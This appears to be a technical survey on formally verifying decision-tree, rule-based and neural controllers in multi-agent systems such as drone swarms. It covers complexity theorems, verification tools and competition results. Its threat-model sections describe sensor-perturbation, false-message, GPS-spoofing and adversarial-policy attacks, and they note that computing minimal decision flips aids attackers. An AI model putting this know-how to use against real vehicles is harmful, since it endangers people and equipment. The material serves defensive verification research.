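# Transparent and Neural Controllers in Safety-Critical Multi-Agent Systems: Verification and Resistance to Attack

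## Controllers, safety properties and attackers

A multi-agent system is a group of machines that share a space and act at the same time, such as a drone swarm, a platoon of lorries, the traffic signals of a district, or two aircraft with collision-avoidance equipment. Each machine runs a controller, also called a policy, which is the function that maps what it observes to the action it takes. There are two broad kinds. A transparent controller is a written or fitted rule that a person can read and trace, such as a decision tree, a short formula or a hand-written coordination law. A neural controller is a deep neural network, usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions in simulation and an algorithm adjusts its weights towards higher reward. Where a wrong action can kill someone or wreck equipment, two questions matter for either kind of controller: whether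 anyone can prove that the system stays out of danger, and how much harm an attacker can do.

### One controller, written three ways

This section borrows a simple setting from *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026). Several drones move on a 20 by 20 grid and try to reach three fixed targets without any two drones entering the same cell. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell up, down, left or right. A run ends after 200 steps or when the drones have captured every target.

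A single row of that grid is enough to write a whole controller out. Drone A flies along the row towards a target g cells ahead, and another drone is n cells ahead of it, so that n = 1 means neighbouring cells and n = 0 a collision. A can advance one cell, stay, or back off one cell. As a decision tree, a chain of yes/no tests that ends in a leaf naming the action, its controller might be:

1. Is n at most 1? If yes, back off.
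2. If not, is g equal to 0? If yes, stay.
3. If not, is n at most 2? If yes, stay. If no, advance.

As a hand-written rule it might be a sum of attraction and repulsion:

v = min(g, 1) − max(0, 3 − n)

The first term pulls A towards its target with strength 1 until it arrives. The second pushes A away from the other drone, starting when the gap falls below three cells and growing by 1 with each cell lost. A advances if v is positive, stays if v is zero and backs off if v is negative. Real swarm rules have the same form with more terms. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) uses an example in which each drone adds up a velocity towards the destination, repulsive velocities from drones that are too close and attractive velocities towards drones that have strayed too far. The model in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses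 in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) gives every such force a named strength and range, with strengths of, for instance, 0.5 for attraction and 5.5 for repulsion from an intruder.

The third version is a small neural network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

h₁ = max(0, 1 − g), h₂ = max(0, 3 − n), v = 1 − h₁ − h₂

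This is the same function as the hand-written rule, because min(g, 1) equals 1 − max(0, 1 − g). A ReLU is therefore not unreadable in itself. A trained network has the same kind of parts, but it may have thousands of them, an algorithm sets their weights, and no single unit has to represent a concept such as "too close". The tree only approximates the other two. When A is on its target and the other drone is two cells away, the tree keeps A in place, while the formula makes it back off. Distillation, which trains a simple controller to imitate a neural one, also tends to produce small differences like this.

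### One decision and a whole run

Some proofs concern a single decision, such as a proof that A does not advance whenever n is at most 2. One can read this off the tree, because the only "advance" leaf is on the branch where n is greater than 2. For the network it takes a line of algebra: if n ≤ 2, then h₂ is at least 1, and h₁ is never negative, so v is at most 0. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse et al., 2025) gives a similar example for a simulated moon lander: is there any state close to the ground in which the controller would push the craft downwards? If a solver shows that there is none, it has proved something about every decision made close to the ground, but not that the lander lands safely.

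For that one needs the closed loop, meaning controller and physical system together, where each action changes the next input. If s is the state, o(s) what the agents observe of it, π the controller and f the physics, then

s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(o(s(t))))

and a run is the sequence of states s(0), s(1), s(2) and so on. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, set out the usual way to state requirements on runs, a logic with operators for "always" and "eventually". Their example is a robot in an office building that must never enter the conference room while people are using it and must at some point visit the break room. The first requirement is a safety property: nothing bad ever happens. If a run violates it, a finite stretch of the run is enough to show so. The second is a liveness property (they file it under the narrower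 name "guarantee"): something good eventually happens. No finite stretch can refute it, since the good thing may still come. Practical requirements often soften both with probabilities and deadlines. Farooq and Iqbal require a collision probability of at most 1% over a run, and at least a 50% chance that the drones capture all three targets within 200 steps.

Drones can satisfy a safety property without ever reaching their targets. Suppose drone B has a mirror copy of A's controller and the two fly towards each other, each with its target beyond the other. Neither advances when the gap is 2 or less, and a gap of 3 or more shrinks by at most 2 in one step, so the gap never falls below 1. This proves safety for every run that starts with the drones in different cells, whether the controller is the tree, the formula or the network. But neither drone ever arrives. If the gap starts out even,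 they end up two cells apart and stay there. If it starts out odd and they have room behind them, the gap ends up alternating between 3 and 1 forever.

Formal verification means finding such proofs, usually by computer. A model checker explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms that the requirement holds or returns a run that breaks it. Reachability analysis computes the reachable set, which is all the states the closed loop can enter from given starting states, and checks whether it contains a bad state. Falsification only searches for a run that breaks the requirement, so failing to find one does not prove that the requirement holds.

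### What several agents add

The safety proof for A relied on the fact that B does not advance at close range either. B's controller is part of A's environment, so replacing it changes the dynamics under which A flies. A proof about one agent's run therefore always depends on an assumption about its neighbours, stated or not.

Dropping the assumption means modelling all the agents at once, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. One drone on the 20 by 20 grid has 400 possible positions, five have about 10 trillion combinations of positions, and seven have more than 10¹⁸. With velocities, messages and the other variables included, Farooq and Iqbal count about 94 million combinations for a single drone. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026) treats each of the four coordinates of two drones as one agent, and reports that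 an existing tool that stores data for every joint cell needed 518 megabytes of memory with 10 cells per coordinate and 17 gigabytes with 20.

Agents also see only part of the state. In the grid task, a drone receives 14 numbers covering its own position and velocity, the targets within two cells and a count of its neighbours. To compensate, it broadcasts one of 128 message codes to the drones within eight cells. This kind of problem is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, here with communication. Hand-written swarm rules depend just as much on messages. In the loop that Yao and colleagues describe, each drone reads its sensors, sends its position and velocity to the others, calculates distances from what it receives, and then picks its command. Part of every controller's input therefore comes from other machines, so a fault in one can affect all of them.

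### Three attackers

A claim that a controller resists attack means little without a threat model. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its attacker by knowledge, capability and objective. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) classifies attackers by knowledge as white-box, with access to the controller's structure and parameters, or black-box, able only to watch or query it. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds an attacker who knows even less and can inject errors into observations but cannot read them. Earlier black-box attacks on cooperative teams, apart from plain noise, needed at least pairs of observations and actions.

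An observation attack alters what an agent senses, within a stated limit. The limit usually takes the form ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the true reading and x′ is the altered one. The true state does not change, so the attack matters only if it changes a decision. Suppose an attacker can falsify A's reading of n by one cell. At a true gap of 2, A may now read 3 and wrongly advance. The drones still never collide, because A advances only at true gaps of 2 or more and B only at 3 or more, which keeps the gap at 1 or above. This argument is a certificate, a proved bound on what a stated class of attack can do. It does not cover larger errors or errors on both drones. With a two-cell error, A keeps advancing however close B is, and B backs off until it reaches the edge of the grid, where A runs into it. With one-cell errors on both drones, each can advance from a gap of 2 into the cell between them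 and collide.

The one-cell attack on A also shows why the attacker's objective needs to be stated. Schott and colleagues distinguish attacks meant to change the immediate action from those meant to change the outcome of the whole run. The one-cell attack succeeds by the first measure but fails by the second. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also measures attacks over the whole run, but its attacker, who has access to the global state and the agents' algorithms, tries to raise the safety cost without reducing the team's reward, so that the attack goes unnoticed.

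A false-message attack alters the messages between agents. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) studies attacks that change only the messages one agent receives. If A learns B's position by radio, a falsified position does the same damage as a falsified sensor reading. A limit like ε suits messages less well, because with 128 discrete codes, neighbouring codes may not have similar meanings.

These two attacks overlap more than they appear to. In Yao and colleagues' threat model, the attacker knows the swarm's control algorithm, its route and the position of an obstacle, and sends false GPS signals to one drone. The attacker cannot add a drone to the swarm, or read or alter messages, which may be encrypted. The targeted drone, otherwise working normally, then broadcasts its wrong position. In their worked example, the false distance between this drone and a neighbour strengthens the attractive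 velocity between them, and the neighbour flies into the obstacle even though its own sensors are working correctly. Encryption does not prevent this attack, and many existing defences would miss it because they ignore GPS deviations of up to about 10 metres as ordinary error.

A hostile agent does harm by how it moves, without tampering with sensors or messages. According to *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gleave and colleagues introduced the learned form of this attack, the adversarial policy, which needs no access to the victim's observations, actions or reward. On the row, a hostile B keeps advancing. A backs away until it reaches the edge of the grid, and then B hits it. Every reading was true and A's controller never advanced at close range, so the proof about single decisions still holds, but the assumption about B was false.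 When the hostile agent is a former teammate, experiments need a control, because part of the harm may come from losing an ally. The same 2025 paper found that a team's failure rate could rise severely when one member merely acted at random.

### Readable, small and easy to verify

People often confuse three properties of a controller: being readable by a person, being small, and being easy for a machine to verify. Readability is usually formalized as simulatability, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines as a person's ability to inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output. Kohler and colleagues divide simulatability into following a single decision and reading the whole controller. The trees that Farooq and Iqbal distilled show the difference. A tree of depth 15 has about 1,800 tests, and one of depth 20 has about 4,200. Each decision in the smaller tree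 takes at most 15 tests, so a patient person could follow any one decision, but nobody is going to read the whole tree and keep it in mind. Farooq and Iqbal seem to accept this, since they call the full trees "verifiable artifacts" and suggest that human auditors look at extracted subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes more generally that a person can no longer work through simple rules by thought once there are very many of them.

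Size is also a poor measure of readability. Kohler and colleagues wrote out trees, linear rules and networks as plain code and measured the time to compute an action and the length of the code. Trees were faster than networks, but a compact network could have shorter code than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Size can mislead even when comparing trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) acknowledges that a larger tree whose tests use clear attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one. The meaning of the inputs affects the readability of every type of model. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that even linear models lose their advantage over deep networks when their inputs are very numerous or heavily engineered.

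Some earlier work treated the speed of verifying trees as evidence that trees are more interpretable. Kohler and colleagues object that the software for verifying trees differs so much from the software for networks that comparing the verification times is not very informative. Their own timings cover only ReLU networks, so they support the narrower conclusion that simpler networks are quicker to verify, but do not show whether trees are quicker to verify than networks. A readable rule can also be hard to verify. The one-line formula for v is about as readable as a controller can be, yet any proof about a run of twenty drones that use it has to deal with their joint state.

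### The two claims

The first claim to test is that transparent controllers are easier to verify. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this claim as common ground among specialists, stating that symbolic approaches are often more transparent and easier to verify, while machine-learning approaches typically scale better. "Often" leaves open, among other things, whether symbolic controllers are still easier to verify once the tree has thousands of nodes or the property concerns a whole team.

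The second claim is that transparent controllers are harder to attack. This is plausible because the strongest white-box attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change of input most changes the output, and a decision tree has no useful gradient. However, Schott and colleagues list many attacks that need no gradient, and attackers, like engineers, can read a transparent controller's rules.

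Evidence for the first claim does not support the second. Drones A and B have a complete safety proof under all three controllers, but a two-cell sensor error still makes them collide because the proof assumes that the sensor readings are correct.

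## What theory proves about checking trees and networks

Theorems about computational complexity bear directly on the claim that transparent controllers are easier to verify, because these theorems hold regardless of the verification software. They clearly support the claim for a single decision by a single tree, but give it much less support for ensembles of trees and for whole runs under either kind of controller.

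### One decision by one tree

Consider a car that follows another car. It brakes if the distance is at most 30 metres, or if the closing speed exceeds 8 metres per second. As a tree:

1. Is the distance at most 30? If yes, brake.
2. If not, is the closing speed at most 8? If yes, keep speed. If no, brake.

The sensors read a distance of 34 and a closing speed of 7, so the tree keeps speed. How large must a sensor error be before it brakes instead? Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, give a method that answers this exactly for any tree whose tests each compare one input with a threshold. Every leaf of such a tree has a box, the set of all inputs that end up at that leaf. The braking tree has three:

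| Distance | Closing speed | Action | Change needed from (34, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 30 | any | brake | distance down by 4 |
| above 30 | at most 8 | keep speed | none |
| above 30 | above 8 | brake | speed up by just over 1 |

If a box runs from l to r along some input, and that input has the value x, the change needed is x − r when x is above r, l − x when x is below l, and 0 when x is already inside. The distance to a box is the largest change it needs in any one input. The answer, 1 in this example, is the shortest distance to a leaf with a different action. A speed error slightly above 1 changes the action, but errors of up to 1 in both inputs at once never do.

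A program can work all this out in one pass through the tree, so the time grows linearly with the number of nodes. Even the tree with about 4,200 tests that Farooq and Iqbal distilled would be easy to check. The same pass can check a rule such as "never advance when the gap is at most 1" by looking for an "advance" leaf whose box overlaps that region.

The method treats an error of one metre as equal to an error of one metre per second, which may not suit the sensors. Suppose the distance reading can be off by up to 5 metres and the speed reading by up to 0.5 metres per second. If we divide each input by its limit, distance is the weak point, because an error of 80% of its limit flips the action, while speed would need an error of twice its limit.

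The result also applies only to the state it starts from. At a distance of 30.1, an error of 0.1 is enough to change the decision, and any tree that uses more than one action has states like this next to its thresholds. The calculation takes little compute, and it is just as useful to an attacker who has a copy of the tree, because it gives the smallest sensor error that changes the decision and the sensor to tamper with.

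### Sums of trees and networks of ReLUs

Each tree in an ensemble is easy to analyse by itself, but the same input must reach a leaf in every tree, so the choice of leaf in one tree restricts the choices in the others. Finding a combination of leaves that is both possible and harmful is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time method for one of them would give such a method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

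The usual proof of NP-completeness translates a known hard problem into the new one. The known problem here is 3-SAT, which asks whether the variables in a list of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂" can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) turns each clause into a small tree, with an input above 0.5 standing for "true". The tree tests the clause's variables in turn, and the single path on which the clause fails ends in a leaf with the value −m, where m is the number of clauses. If every other leaf has the value 1, the trees add up to m when all clauses hold and to at most −1 when any clause fails. A method that could always decide quickly whether the sum can be positive could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Each tree has only three tests, so a person could read any one of them in seconds.

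Chen and colleagues show that an exact check of K trees with at most n leaves each and d inputs takes time of at most order n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. The time is therefore polynomial if either the number of trees or the number of inputs stays fixed. With 25 trees of 100 leaves, the first expression is 10⁵⁰. The second is about 10¹¹ with three inputs, which is feasible, but about 6 × 10⁵¹ with the 14 inputs of the grid drones, so neither limit guarantees a feasible check for them. These are upper limits, and a particular ensemble may need far less work.

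For neural networks, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, translate 3-SAT into a network of ReLUs. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

Each clause's y value is 1 if at least one of its terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. A final unit adds up the y values, and the question is whether the total can equal the number of clauses.

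Real inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and the original proof fails to rule this out. For each input x, the proof adds the term max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), with a small ε, and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. This is meant to keep x close to 0 or 1, but x = ½ gives 0 and passes. If every input is ½, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as satisfied, even when the formula has no solution. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, identified flaws in the proof, including this one, and repaired them. (One possible repair is to require the extra term to equal ε exactly, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.) The theorem still holds, and they proved a stronger version. The problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so making a network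 shallow is not enough to make it easy to check. It also remains NP-hard if all weights and biases come from just three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

Their repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Once a solver has fixed which ReLUs are active (passing their input on) and which are inactive, the network is a linear function, and checking it is a linear program, which takes polynomial time to solve. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units. The two-ReLU network for drone A has at most four, while a network with 300 ReLUs has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the whole check takes polynomial time.

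This matters for hand-written rules too, since any formula built from min and max can be rewritten as a ReLU network, as drone A's was. Drone A's formula is easy to check because it has only two min or max terms, but a person could write one with hundreds. Under these theorems, a single tree or a short formula is easy to check, while large ensembles, long formulas and large networks are hard, so the line between easy and hard does not separate transparent controllers from neural ones.

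### Ensembles designed to be easy to check

One response to a hard problem is to train only models that avoid it. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) does this for ensembles that decide by majority vote. It illustrates the difficulty with three trees that test the same input against the thresholds 10, 12 and 17. Suppose the true value is 11 and an attacker can change it by up to 2. Lowering it to 10 or less flips the first tree, and raising it above 12 flips the second, but no single value flips both, so the majority never changes. Someone who checked the trees one by one would find two of the three vulnerable and wrongly conclude that the attacker could change the majority.

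An attacker who can change an input by up to k can move it anywhere in a range of width 2k. So if thresholds on the same input are always more than 2k apart in different trees, the attacker can push that input across thresholds in at most one tree. For k = 2, the thresholds 12 and 17 are far enough apart, but 10 and 12 are not. Calzavara and colleagues call an ensemble "large-spread" if this condition holds for every input. Attacks on different trees then change different inputs, so an attacker can combine them without interference. The verifier uses the linear-time method to find the smallest successful attack on each tree, sorts the trees by the size of that attack, and checks whether the smallest attacks on a majority of trees together stay within the attacker's limit. For N nodes in m trees, this takes time of order N + m log m.

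The large-spread condition makes training harder and can reduce accuracy. Choosing a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing ensemble is NP-hard. In the ordinary forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, every pair of trees violated the condition, so their algorithm also shifts thresholds apart. Accuracy usually fell by no more than 0.03, but that of a malware classifier with 101 trees fell from 0.98 to 0.88 or 0.89, depending on k. They tested classifiers of images, malware and web spam, so the loss could be different for a controller.

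The benefit also depends on how the ensemble combines its trees and how one measures the attack. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to boosted ensembles, which add up numerical scores instead of counting votes. If the limit applies to each input separately, the attacker can pick the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree, and the check still takes polynomial time. If all the changes share one limit, the attacker has to weigh small changes with small effects against larger changes with larger effects. Finding the best mix is NP-hard again, even with a large spread, though the paper's algorithm for this case runs quickly in practice.

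### Whole runs

The linear-time result for trees does not carry over to the closed loop. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) studies the reach-avoid problem, which is to decide whether a system starting from any state in a given set reaches a goal region in time without entering a forbidden region. The paper proves that for a system controlled by a single decision tree, this problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is bounded and undecidable when it is not. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most researchers expect its hardest problems to be harder than those of NP. Undecidable means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

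Both results hold even when each step only adds the action u to the state, s(t+1) = s(t) + u. The difficulty therefore comes from the tree rather than from complicated physics, because the tree can make such a system work as a computer.

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. A fixed table determines what it writes, which way it moves and which internal state it enters next. For the result about bounded runs, Schilling and colleagues use a version that never leaves the part of the tape holding its input. The state of the controlled system has one number for the symbol in each cell, one for the machine's internal state and one for its position on the tape. The tree tests the internal state first, with questions such as "at most 0?" and "at most 1?", then the position, then the symbol in that cell. Each combination of the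 three has its own leaf, and the action there is the change from the old numbers to the new ones, so each control step carries out one step of the machine.

The example has three internal states, three cells and four symbols, which gives a tree of 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 leaves. The system starts in the state (2, 1, 3, 0, 1). The first three numbers are the tape, which holds a 1 between two end markers. The last two are the internal state, 0, and the position, 1. The tree outputs the action (0, −1, 0, 2, 1), so the next state is (2, 0, 3, 2, 2). The machine has replaced the 1 with a 0, moved one cell to the right and entered internal state 2, which means "accept". If the goal region is every state whose fourth number is 2, the system reaches its goal exactly when the machine accepts its input. A general method for checking trees would therefore also work for predicting what such machines do.

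The system in this proof starts from a single known state, so one could find the answer by simulating it, but the run can be very long. The proof sets the step limit to the number of situations the machine can be in, which is 576 in the example. For the same machine with an input of 20 symbols, the limit is about 10¹⁵, which takes only 51 binary digits to write down. A "bounded" run can therefore be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. The theorem has little bearing on checking that a vehicle will be safe for the next 30 steps.

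For runs without a time limit, Schilling and colleagues instead encode a program with two counters. The program can add 1 to either counter, subtract 1, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. The system needs only three numbers to represent the program's state, one for each counter and one for the current line. Such programs can compute anything that a computer can, so no algorithm can always tell whether they stop, or whether the system reaches its goal. The proof needs counters that can grow without limit. Drones on a finite grid with a finite set of messages have no such counters, so an exhaustive search would in principle always finish, although it might take far too long.

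Schilling and colleagues note that closed loops with neural networks can also simulate any Turing machine, and that with nonlinear physics, reachability is undecidable even without a controller. Trees are easier to check than networks for a single decision, but under these theorems they lose that advantage in a closed loop.

### How the sets multiply

Short runs are also hard to verify, because a proof has to cover every starting state. The algorithm of Schilling and colleagues tracks a set of states through the tree. If the set lies entirely on one side of a test, the algorithm follows that branch. Otherwise it splits the set and follows both parts, since they may receive different actions. A tree with L leaves can split a set into as many as L parts in one step, and each part can be split again in the next, so there may be up to L^k sets after k steps. With 5 leaves and 10 steps, that is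 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million.

Adding agents increases the exponent. Three agents with 5 leaves each have 5³ = 125 combinations of leaves at every step, and so up to 125¹⁰ = 5³⁰ sets after 10 steps, or about 9 × 10²⁰. For N agents with L leaves each, the limit after k steps is L^(kN), so doubling the number of agents raises it as much as doubling the number of steps.

Schilling and colleagues see an advantage for networks here. A neural controller with a continuous output usually gives similar actions in similar states, so an analysis can often carry a small set of states forward as one small set. A tree can give very different actions in similar states. For example, at a distance of 34, the braking tree maintains speed when the closing speed is 7.99 but brakes when it is 8.01. If a set contains both states, its parts move apart, and the verifier usually has to draw a slightly larger box around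 each part to keep the calculation manageable. These margins add up over time and can make a safe system look unsafe.

The argument depends more on the type of output than on the network itself. Drone A's network computes a continuous number, but the drone acts only on that number's sign, so its actions change abruptly, as a tree's do. A network that picks one of a few fixed manoeuvres therefore loses much of this advantage.

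A verifier can also use a tree's structure to avoid splitting sets. Often a set reaches only one leaf, and a set that reaches several leaves with the same action doesn't need to be split. In the braking tree, a set with distances from 28 to 36 and closing speeds from 8.5 to 9 overlaps two leaves, but the action in both is to brake. In the experience of Schilling and colleagues, the amount of computation depends mainly on how often sets straddle a decision boundary, and tree size is a poor predictor of it.

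### Worst cases and trained controllers

A worst-case theorem shows that some problems of a given type are hard for every algorithm. The trees and networks in the proofs were built to encode logic puzzles and computer programs, not trained to control braking or flight. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* notes that, despite its own theorem, ensembles produced by ordinary training may still be easy to analyse in practice.

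Experience with single decisions partly confirms this. Katz and colleagues checked 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved one property for 41 of the networks with about 1.5 million case splits in total, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns that a single network allows in theory. The check timed out on the other four. For one network at one input, proving that errors of up to 0.01 could not change the advice took 6 seconds, but proving it for errors of up to 0.1 took about four hours, probably because more ReLUs can switch on or off within the larger region.

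Ensembles behave in much the same way. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, found exact checking practical for up to 25 trees of depth up to 20 when there were few inputs, but many inputs caused a combinatorial explosion. Calzavara and colleagues ran an existing verifier on about 4,200 images of digits classified by an ordinary forest of 101 trees. It decided roughly nine in ten cases within a second each, but 166 were still undecided after ten minutes each. Their own verifier decided every case for a large-spread forest of the same size in 129 seconds in total.

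Verifying a tree in the closed loop can take far less work than the theoretical limit suggests. Schilling and colleagues verified a tree with 177 nodes, 89 of them leaves, that steers a simulated quadrotor for 30 control cycles. The theoretical limit is 89³⁰, or about 3 × 10⁵⁸ sets, yet the proof took minutes on a laptop. But a general-purpose tool that could not use the tree's structure got stuck on their test systems the first time it had to split a set. Their own method failed in a first attempt on a harder task, swinging up a hanging pole and balancing it on a cart.

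Assuming, as most researchers do, that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, the theorems imply that no tool can be quick on every ensemble, network or closed loop. Finding out whether a particular tree is easier to verify than a particular network that does the same job takes an experiment. The theorems also don't establish how quickly the number of sets grows in practice in a team, and neither do the experiments of Schilling and colleagues, since each of their systems has only one controller.

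## How neural controllers are verified, and what the competitions show

Computing exactly which outputs a ReLU network can produce is NP-complete, so verification tools start with a fast approximation and use more exact methods only where it is too coarse. The approximation has to be sound, which means that a tool using it never verifies an unsafe controller, though it may fail to verify a safe one. Tools ensure this by computing a set that contains every possible output, and usually some impossible ones too.

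### Bounding a network over a set of inputs

The simplest method passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. For drone A's network, one pass is enough to show that A never advances when the other drone is at most two cells away (n ≤ 2). At that distance, h₂ = max(0, 3 − n) lies between 1 and 3, and h₁ = max(0, 1 − g) lies between 0 and 1. Therefore v = 1 − h₁ − h₂ lies between −3 and 0.

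Intervals are often too loose, though. One example is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) and x lies between −1 and 1. Each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts y in [0, 2]. But y is the absolute value of x, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both ReLUs depending on the same x, which prevents them from both outputting 1. If safety required y to stay below 1.5, the proof would fail even though the network is safe.

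Linear relaxation keeps the connection to x by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the line through the two end points gives an upper bound:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, this becomes ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add the two upper bounds, x cancels and the total is 1. Each ReLU is also at least 0, so y lies in [0, 1], which is its exact range.

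For a deep network, the tool works through the layers from the input onwards, because it needs each neuron's l and u before it can draw that neuron's lines. It then substitutes the lines back, layer by layer, until the output lies between two linear functions of the inputs. Over a box of inputs, a linear function takes its largest and smallest values at corners, so the bounds are easy to compute. A ReLU whose input can't change sign within the box is already linear and adds no error. For the others, the upper line is too high by at most −lu/(u − l), which is 0.5 when z ranges from −1 to 1 but only 0.05 when it ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. Smaller input sets therefore give tighter output bounds, because fewer ReLUs need relaxing and each relaxation adds less error.

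The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1, because αz never exceeds ReLU(z). Suppose we want a lower bound on y − x/2. Setting α = 0 for both ReLUs gives −0.5. Raising α to 0.5 for ReLU(x) gives x/2 − x/2 = 0, which is exact. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, searches for good bounds by gradient ascent, according to its developers in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

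Sometimes no choice of lines gives tight enough bounds. The network w = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x outputs 0 for every x, but the best lines only bound w between −0.5 and 0.5. Splitting the problem at x = 0 gives a bound of exactly 0 in both cases, because each ReLU is linear on either side. Branch-and-bound repeats this kind of splitting. The tool computes bounds for each case, drops the cases they settle, and splits the rest, either by cutting an input range in two or by treating a ReLU as active in one case and inactive in the other. The β part of α,β-CROWN incorporates the constraints from each split into the linear bounds. Every round of splitting can double the number of cases, which is how the exponential worst case arises in practice.

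### Checks of a network alone

Tools can apply this method to a network alone, without modelling the physics of the system it controls. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) expresses the task as a precondition on the network's inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. In its example, from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the network must not advise that the aircraft is clear of conflict if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

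The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has tested research tools on problems like this every year since 2020. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks, with nine more benchmarks in a separate track. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best total became 100. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The winner solved 2,575 problems, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026) scheduled the next edition's results for a conference in Lisbon in July 2026.

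The largest network in the 2025 competition had 138 million parameters, but it classified images. The benchmarks closer to control use much smaller networks, with about 13,000 parameters for each ACAS Xu network and 1,000 to 4,000 for a set of nine standard control tasks. Network size also means little unless we know how large a set of inputs was checked. One image benchmark allows each pixel to change by 1/255, and another covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a flight controller has to be safe over a whole region of positions and speeds.

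The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how the network that computes it is written. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that ReLUs which never changed sign now do. The new network is harder to verify, but it gives the same output for every input and so is equally safe. A slow proof is therefore weak evidence that a controller's behaviour is complicated.

The competition also exposed a gap between proofs and running code. The organisers found that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not another, because the hardware rounds differently. When they accepted only counterexamples that worked on their own machines, they counted 62 wrong or unsupported answers, 55 of them from SobolBox, a sampling tool that is not claimed to be sound. When they tolerated a discrepancy of one millionth, the count rose to 495, of which 58 came from four other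 tools. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between verification with real numbers and networks that compute in floating point. A tree that only compares sensor readings with thresholds does no arithmetic, so this gap does not arise inside the controller.

The count of wrong answers is a lower bound, because on most benchmarks nobody knows the right answer in advance, and a false proof goes unnoticed unless some tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks have known answers. One has counterexamples placed where standard searches tend to miss them, and the other encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as the hardness proofs do.

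### From one decision to a run

To verify a closed loop, a tool has to alternate between the network and the physics. The controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action until the next reading, so each interval becomes one round of the calculation:

1. Enclose all current states in a set, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's output over that set.
3. Follow the physics for one control period, for every state in the set and every action within the bounds, and check whether any state along the way is unsafe.
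4. Enclose the resulting states in a new set and go back to step 2.

Errors can build up quickly. Suppose the physics adds the action to the state, x(t+1) = x(t) + u, and the network outputs u = −x/2, so the state halves at each step. Let x start anywhere between −1 and 1. If the tool tracks only the range of u (−0.5 to 0.5 at the first step), and not how u depends on x, its range for the next state is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps its range is almost ±58, while the true states all lie within 0.001 of zero.

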